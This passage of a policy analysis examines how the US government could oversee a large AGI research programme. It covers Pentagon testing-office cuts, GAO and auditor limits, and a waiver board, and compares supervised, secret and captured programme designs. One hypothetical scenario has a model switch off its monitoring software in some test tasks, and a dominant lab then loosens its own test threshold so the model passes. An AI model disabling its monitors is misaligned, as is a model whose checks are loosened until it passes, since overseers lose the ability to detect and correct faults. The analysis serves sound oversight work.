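The events of 2026 suggest that the state doesn't need large contracts if it mainly wants to delay dangerous models, inspect them early and decide who gets them first. The June order also changed some of Anthropic's technical work, since the company trained a new filter and offered researchers and computing power to the government.

But that filter suited an order because Anthropic knew which technique it had to block, could test whether the filter worked, and could not sell its best public model until officials were satisfied. Nobody could write an equally clear order to invent a safer way of training AI or to build AGI. A lab under pressure could assign a few people to the government's problem and keep its best researchers on its own work. Even the amount of computing power that Anthropic promised is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company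 has delivered it. A contract could specify the amount and give officials the right to check.

Keeping an order of this kind in place also does harm. The June order cut off organisations that were using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems, and within two weeks the government had to restore access for some of them. It also barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from using the company's newest models, which would have worked against a government that wanted the lab to make faster progress.

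Even a government that pays for research has trouble directing it, as the US Army found with Future Combat Systems, but it can at least choose and fund work that a lab would not otherwise do.

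## One AGI programme under three kinds of oversight

A contract can give the government the right to check a lab's work, but that right is useful only if someone has the skill and authority to use it. At the Pentagon, an independent testing office, contract auditors and an inspector general would do the checking, while GAO would review the programme for Congress. The testing office has lost most of its civilian posts since 2025, and the department has made it easier to waive its own checks on AI. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and plan to examine defence contracts more closely.

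### The Pentagon's testing office

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun had failed its tests. The military services run their own tests, but the office oversees testing on major programmes and tells the Secretary of Defense and Congress whether the weapons work in realistic conditions.

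In May 2025 Pete Hegseth cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that only 82 civilians and 12 military staff worked there at the time. Hegseth said a review had found redundant work that the law did not require, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year. His order allowed for 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. The office had 45 posts by September 2025, so it may just have reached its new size, although Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) calls this a partial recovery.

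The number of programmes it oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some had finished testing, and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others. But staff told GAO that each of them was covering more programmes, including some in fields they did not know well. GAO also found that staff lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. It concluded that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults, though it did not identify a case where this had happened.

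An AGI programme might avoid the office's oversight. The Pentagon has a fast-track route, the middle tier of acquisition, for projects it hopes to finish within five years. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on this route. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) raises the question of whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee fast-track and classified programmes. Without that requirement, officials could probably leave a classified AGI programme off the office's list.

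By the end of July 2026, the Pentagon had also taken the office's annual reports off its public website, and readers now need a departmental access card to see them. An official said adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The worry is reasonable for new reports, but foreign governments have had years to copy the old ones. POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, has put an archive of them online.

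### Auditors, the inspector general and GAO

The Defense Contract Audit Agency checks whether contractors' bills and accounts are accurate, so it would examine a lab's costs under a cost-plus contract. Defense One (2026) reported that GAO found the audit agency and at least two other Pentagon bodies had not given Congress the required explanation of planned staff cuts.

The department's inspector general can demand internal documents and subpoena contractors. In 2022 the office found that officials running the Army's headset programme had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would accept the device. The Secretary of Defense can block an investigation to protect certain national security information, but Congress must then receive an explanation. Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025. A federal judge later ruled that he had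 broken the law by not giving Congress proper notice, but did not reinstate them.

GAO can examine agencies' records and publish what it finds, but agencies can legally reject its recommendations. *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* (Noury, 2026) reports that Russ Vought, the White House budget director, told agencies in March 2026 that GAO's views are "not binding", and had earlier said that GAO "shouldn't exist". In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations about the Pentagon's testing policies. The department accepted seven and partly accepted five, but had not carried out any by August 2026, according to Warren's office.

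The department can also limit what GAO publishes. It blocked the release of a GAO report on the F-35 by labelling it controlled information, according to Lebanon24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة*, which cites the magazine Responsible Statecraft.

### Fewer staff and less cost data

The Pentagon eliminated about 78,000 civilian positions in 2025, roughly 10% of its civilian workforce. GAO found that the Pentagon had no plan to review the effects. The total covers every kind of job, so it does not show how many contract specialists left. *Governance as a “Blocker”* (2026), an article on the Pentagon's AI strategy, argues that retirements, buyouts and layoffs have depleted the acquisition workforce just as the strategy requires its members to use more judgement.

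Officials may also have less information to judge with. The Truth in Negotiations Act normally requires contractors to certify their cost and pricing data, but *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) explains that two exemptions matter for AI. The first covers commercial products, and Congress widened it in the 1990s to include military equipment "of a type" that private customers buy. Honeywell doubled the price of a helicopter engine after it qualified for this exemption. The second covers "other transaction" agreements.

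In 2025 Hegseth told the department to buy most software through one of two routes, and the exemptions apply to both. The exemptions are sensible for an existing chatbot, because officials can compare its price with what companies pay, but $20 billion of custom research would have no market price. Lawmakers also proposed cutting back the disclosures that year. Gledhill warned in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* that this would make it harder for officials to negotiate fair prices.

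The public learns even less about other transaction agreements. The Pentagon announces many awards and the sums it has committed, but the frontier labs' contract documents became public only through a lawsuit. The military's inventories of its AI systems are also secret. A voter could find out that a lab had received $5 billion, but probably not which tests it had passed to earn it.

### The board for waiving "blockers"

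In his January 2026 memorandum on AI strategy, Hegseth set up a Barrier Removal Board to deal with what he called "blockers", including slow data sharing, security approvals, testing and certification, contracting and hiring. The board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute, or refer the problem upwards, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Hegseth also wants the department to have the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for choosing vendors.

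Suppose Pentagon policy requires six weeks of security tests before staff can use a new model on a classified network. If no law requires those tests, the board can cancel them, but it cannot cancel the AI security and assessment requirements that Congress put into the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* describes as binding. Congress could therefore protect any other test it considered essential by writing it into law.

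*Governance as a "Blocker"* objects that the board makes officials negotiate for ordinary safeguards. This seems right, though some waivers would do no harm. A rule written for software that changes every five years may be useless for a model that changes every three months. But the board judges a rule by how much it delays AI, and outsiders can't tell whether a particular waiver removed needless paperwork or the only test that would have found a fault.

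### Why reformers want faster buying

Slow procurement can be dangerous. If approval takes a year and labs release a better model every four months, soldiers will always use a model about three generations behind. An adversary with faster procurement could find weaknesses in American networks, or plan an attack, before the military had the tools to respond. Hegseth has said "we mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". In a speech reported by Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treated obstacles to testing and contracting as operational risks.

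Gene Dodaro, then the head of GAO, also called the Pentagon "alarmingly slow" at delivering new weapons, according to Defense Daily. But the older, slower process did not guarantee good contracts. Emil Michael found dozens of restrictions in AI agreements signed under the Biden administration and said they could prevent staff from planning an operation that might involve explosions, according to iTnews' *AI contract restrictions could threaten military missions, US official says*.

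But GAO's remedy is for the Pentagon to involve testers earlier and start with mature technology, because faults found late are one of the main causes of delay. Future Combat Systems skipped an early review and still produced no armoured vehicles after six years. The reformers have a strong case against approvals that take months because nobody is available to read the documents. Cutting the testing office would not fix that and could make the wait longer.

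### What the new Congress could do

Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, wants to re-establish its investigations subcommittee and examine contracts with private companies, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

The new majority will find it hard to pass laws that Trump opposes. Associated Press' *Democrats win the US House and Senate* reported that he has promised vetoes. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. By 12 November Democrats and their allies had won at least 255 House seats and 55 Senate seats, so they would need votes from up to 35 Republicans in the House and up to 12 in the Senate.

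Congress has more power over money, because either chamber can refuse to fund a new programme. It could also attach conditions to the annual defence bills, which a president is reluctant to veto. For example, it could withhold a quarter of an AGI programme's budget until the testing office was fully staffed and reporting publicly. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* argues that such pressure will be necessary because the administration has already refused to follow some of the limits in the 2026 defence act.

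Committees can also demand documents and testimony, but on 20 November Trump made this harder. He ordered federal contractors to tell the White House about any congressional request concerning their work with the executive branch, and to withhold communications that officials consider privileged. A company that disobeys could lose its contracts and be unable to win new ones, according to *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress* (Higham, 2026).

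Presidents of both parties have used executive privilege to protect confidential advice, though courts do not always accept the claim. A lab's test results may not be covered. But the lab would have to choose between displeasing a congressional committee and risking its government contracts, and a court might take longer to resolve the dispute than the lab takes to train its next model.

### An imaginary $60 billion programme

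The programme described here is an illustration. Its figures are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and they are not forecasts.

Suppose the government spends $60 billion a year on AGI research at three labs. This is about half the cost of a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and 5.6% of the $1.07 trillion in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The government could run it in three ways:

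- **Supervised.** Congress authorises the programme and publishes its budget. Each lab gets $5 billion a quarter, but only after independent testers confirm that it has met a milestone, much as NASA paid for cargo spacecraft. Inspectors who report to Congress can stop work. They cost $600 million a year, or 1% of the budget.
- **Secret.** Able officials run the programme for the president, with their own scientists to check the labs, like the wartime Army. They also pay each lab $20 billion a year. A few congressional leaders know the total.
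- **Captured.** One lab gets $48 billion a year and the other two get $6 billion each. The dominant lab writes the tests and chooses the subcontractors, as Boeing did for much of Future Combat Systems. The government repays its costs.

| | Supervised | Secret | Captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of a failed safety test | Testers, officials and Congress; the public gets a summary | The lab and a small group of officials | The lab, and officials if it tells them |
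| Who can withhold the payment | The inspectors | The programme's director | The director, at the risk of halting the programme |
| Who learns that costs are rising | Congress and the public | The director, the president and perhaps a few legislators | The lab first, officials much later |
| Who can refuse a doubtful use | The lab, the inspectors or a court | The director, until the president appoints another | The dominant lab's chief executive |

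### A model fails a safety test

Three weeks before a payment date, a model switches off the software that monitors it in 6 of 1,000 test tasks, though the contract allows at most one.

In the supervised programme, the inspectors stop work on the model and withhold the lab's $5 billion. Engineers take six weeks to fix the fault, and the testers need another two to confirm the fix. If half of the lab's federal money goes on computing reserved for this work, eight idle weeks cost the lab about $1.5 billion. The other two labs learn about the fault and check their own models for it.

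The lab would probably tell its allies in Congress that a trivial error was putting the country behind China. The inspectors have to be independent of the programme's managers because the managers want it to succeed. NASA took longer to reach an honest verdict on Starliner's flight because it wanted to keep Boeing in the crew programme.

The secret programme may handle the fault slightly better. Its scientists spot the problem, the director stops work that afternoon, and the scientists confirm the repair as the engineers finish it. The six-week halt costs $1.2 billion. But this outcome depends entirely on the director. If the president had promised a demonstration that month, the director could pay the lab and keep the result secret. Capable people also ran Hanford, and its neighbours learned of the contamination only decades later.

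In the captured programme, the dominant lab finds the fault and decides its own test was too strict. It raises the limit from one failure per 1,000 tasks to ten, and officials agree because they have nobody else to hire. Officials had similar reasons when they lowered an F-35 supply target while negotiating with Lockheed Martin. The lab receives its quarterly $12 billion on time. If agencies then give the model 100,000 tasks a day and it behaves as it did in the test, it will switch off its monitoring about 600 times a day.

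This could happen without a lab lying. Toh and Ayoub describe a 2022 review of the Pentagon's responsible-AI guidelines, which found that contractors often left out basic details of how their algorithms worked. The department lacked the staff and tools to check compliance, and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor".

### Costs rise by 40%

Chips and electricity then become more expensive, and the programme's annual cost rises from $60 billion to $84 billion.

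The supervised programme has fixed payments, so each lab is suddenly $8 billion a year short. Anthropic could cover that from its savings for some time, but a lab that was already losing money might have to stop. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026), Trump made fixed prices the default for federal contracts in April 2026, and agencies now need senior approval to pay research costs as they arise. But the government cannot use a fixed price to make the labs do $28 billion of work for $20 billion indefinitely.

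Congress could therefore add $24 billion, pay two labs their full costs for $56 billion and drop the third, or ask for less. It would have to decide early if the law required a review once costs had grown by 25%, to $75 billion, whatever the cause of the growth. The Army avoided such a review of Future Combat Systems by attributing cost growth to changes in scope. Congress might still pay the whole bill, just as it added money to NASA's cargo programme.

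The secret programme's officials see the labs' bills, so they may notice the increase within weeks and find some savings. They still need up to $24 billion more. That is 2.2% of the defence bill, small enough to spread across accounts with vague names. The few legislators who know about the programme could approve the money but would have no cleared staff to check whether it was needed. Nobody would publicly ask whether the country wanted to spend $84 billion a year on AGI. Congress funded the Manhattan Project in much the same way.

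The government has the least choice in the captured programme. The dominant lab's costs rise to $67.2 billion and each smaller lab's to $8.4 billion. Even if officials drop both smaller labs, the programme is still $7.2 billion over budget and has no other supplier. Without certified cost data, officials cannot tell how much of the dominant lab's extra $19.2 billion comes from higher prices. If a tenth of that increase were waste or padding, taxpayers would lose $1.9 billion a year.

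### The president asks for a doubtful use

Someone leaks details of the programme to a newspaper. To find the source, the president wants a model to search location and financial records bought from data brokers. The White House's lawyers think this is legal, but other lawyers disagree. The search would cover 50 million Americans, so if it wrongly flagged one in 10,000, investigators would have 5,000 innocent suspects.

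The law that created the supervised programme requires the president's lawyers to send their reasoning to the inspectors and two committees of Congress. A lab can refuse and keep its payments until a court rules. A ruling might take a month, about as long as Anthropic waited for its first order against the Pentagon. If there really is a dangerous leaker, the delay gives that person another month to do harm.

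The protection for a lab that refuses is essential because, under the appeals court's September ruling on Anthropic, the Pentagon can treat a lab's refusals as a supply-chain risk. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The committees also have to read what they receive. Congress did not press Hegseth when his letters about Anthropic left out the explanation the law required.

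In the secret programme, an able director might object and even resign, but the president could then appoint somebody more willing. The labs have probably agreed to "any lawful use", so to object, they would have to argue with the government's lawyers in private and risk losing their contracts. The 5,000 people would not know about the search, so they could not challenge it in court. There would be no delay, and the search would appear to cost almost nothing.

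The dominant lab in the captured programme has a better chance of refusing, because the government cannot replace it. Even after designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the Pentagon allowed exemptions from its ban for critical work where "no viable alternative exists", according to Reuters' *Pentagon Opens Door to Anthropic Use Beyond 6-Month Phaseout* (2026). NASA depended on SpaceX in a similar way when Elon Musk threatened to withdraw the company's Dragon spacecraft.

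But this makes a chief executive the only judge of what the government may do. The executive might refuse the search on principle, or agree to it in return for an easier safety test. They could also refuse a lawful and urgent request because it was bad for business, as the Pentagon feared Anthropic would.

### What good supervision costs

The supervised programme spends $600 million a year on inspectors and loses two more weeks than the secret one when a model fails a test. If unskilled testers wrongly stopped each of the three labs for eight weeks once a year, the idle computing capacity would waste $4.6 billion, or nearly 8% of the budget. Independent testing is therefore poor value without enough skilled testers, and the Pentagon's testing office would struggle to provide them at its present size.

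The secret programme avoids some of this expense as long as its officials remain able and honest, but that can change quickly. Hegseth's memorandum of May 2025 ended the testing office's contractor support within seven days, and Congress and the press could respond only because they knew the office existed. If a president replaced the scientists in a secret programme with people who trusted the largest lab, the programme could become a captured one without anyone outside noticing.

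### Signs to watch for

The contract's testing terms would be the best early sign of how strong supervision will be. If the lab or the programme's managers both choose the tests and certify the results, supervision is weak, however many inspectors the government employs. Trump's June 2026 memorandum on military AI calls for standard methods of testing high-security systems, according to Small Wars Journal. The strength of supervision will depend partly on whether independent testers help write those methods and whether the Barrier Removal Board can waive them.

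The testing office's list and budget would show whether an unclassified programme had any outside tester. Lebanon24 reported that the administration proposed cutting that budget by two-thirds for 2027. A Congress that wanted a supervised programme would probably restore the office's staff before funding the labs, because training testers takes longer than signing a contract.

Public spending records can show whether one supplier dominates a programme. The Pentagon's AI portal offers several companies' models, but that is weak evidence of how research money is distributed. A lab that received more than half of a programme's obligations for two consecutive years would be hard to replace, especially if its rivals had no staff with security clearances.

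Outsiders would have to detect a secret programme indirectly. Classified budget accounts might grow without explanation, well-known researchers might stop publishing, and large data centres might have no obvious customer. None of these would be proof, because labs have commercial reasons for secrecy and the Pentagon has many other classified projects. From January 2027, the labs' replies to congressional committees will also provide clues. A lab that sends its test results is under some outside supervision, while one that refers every question to the White House may not be.

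A withheld payment may be the most reliable sign that oversight is working. NASA withheld money from Rocketplane Kistler, while the Army set Boeing much easier milestones. In a long and difficult research programme, some labs should fail some tests. If the government never withholds money, the tests are probably too easy or officials are ignoring the results.
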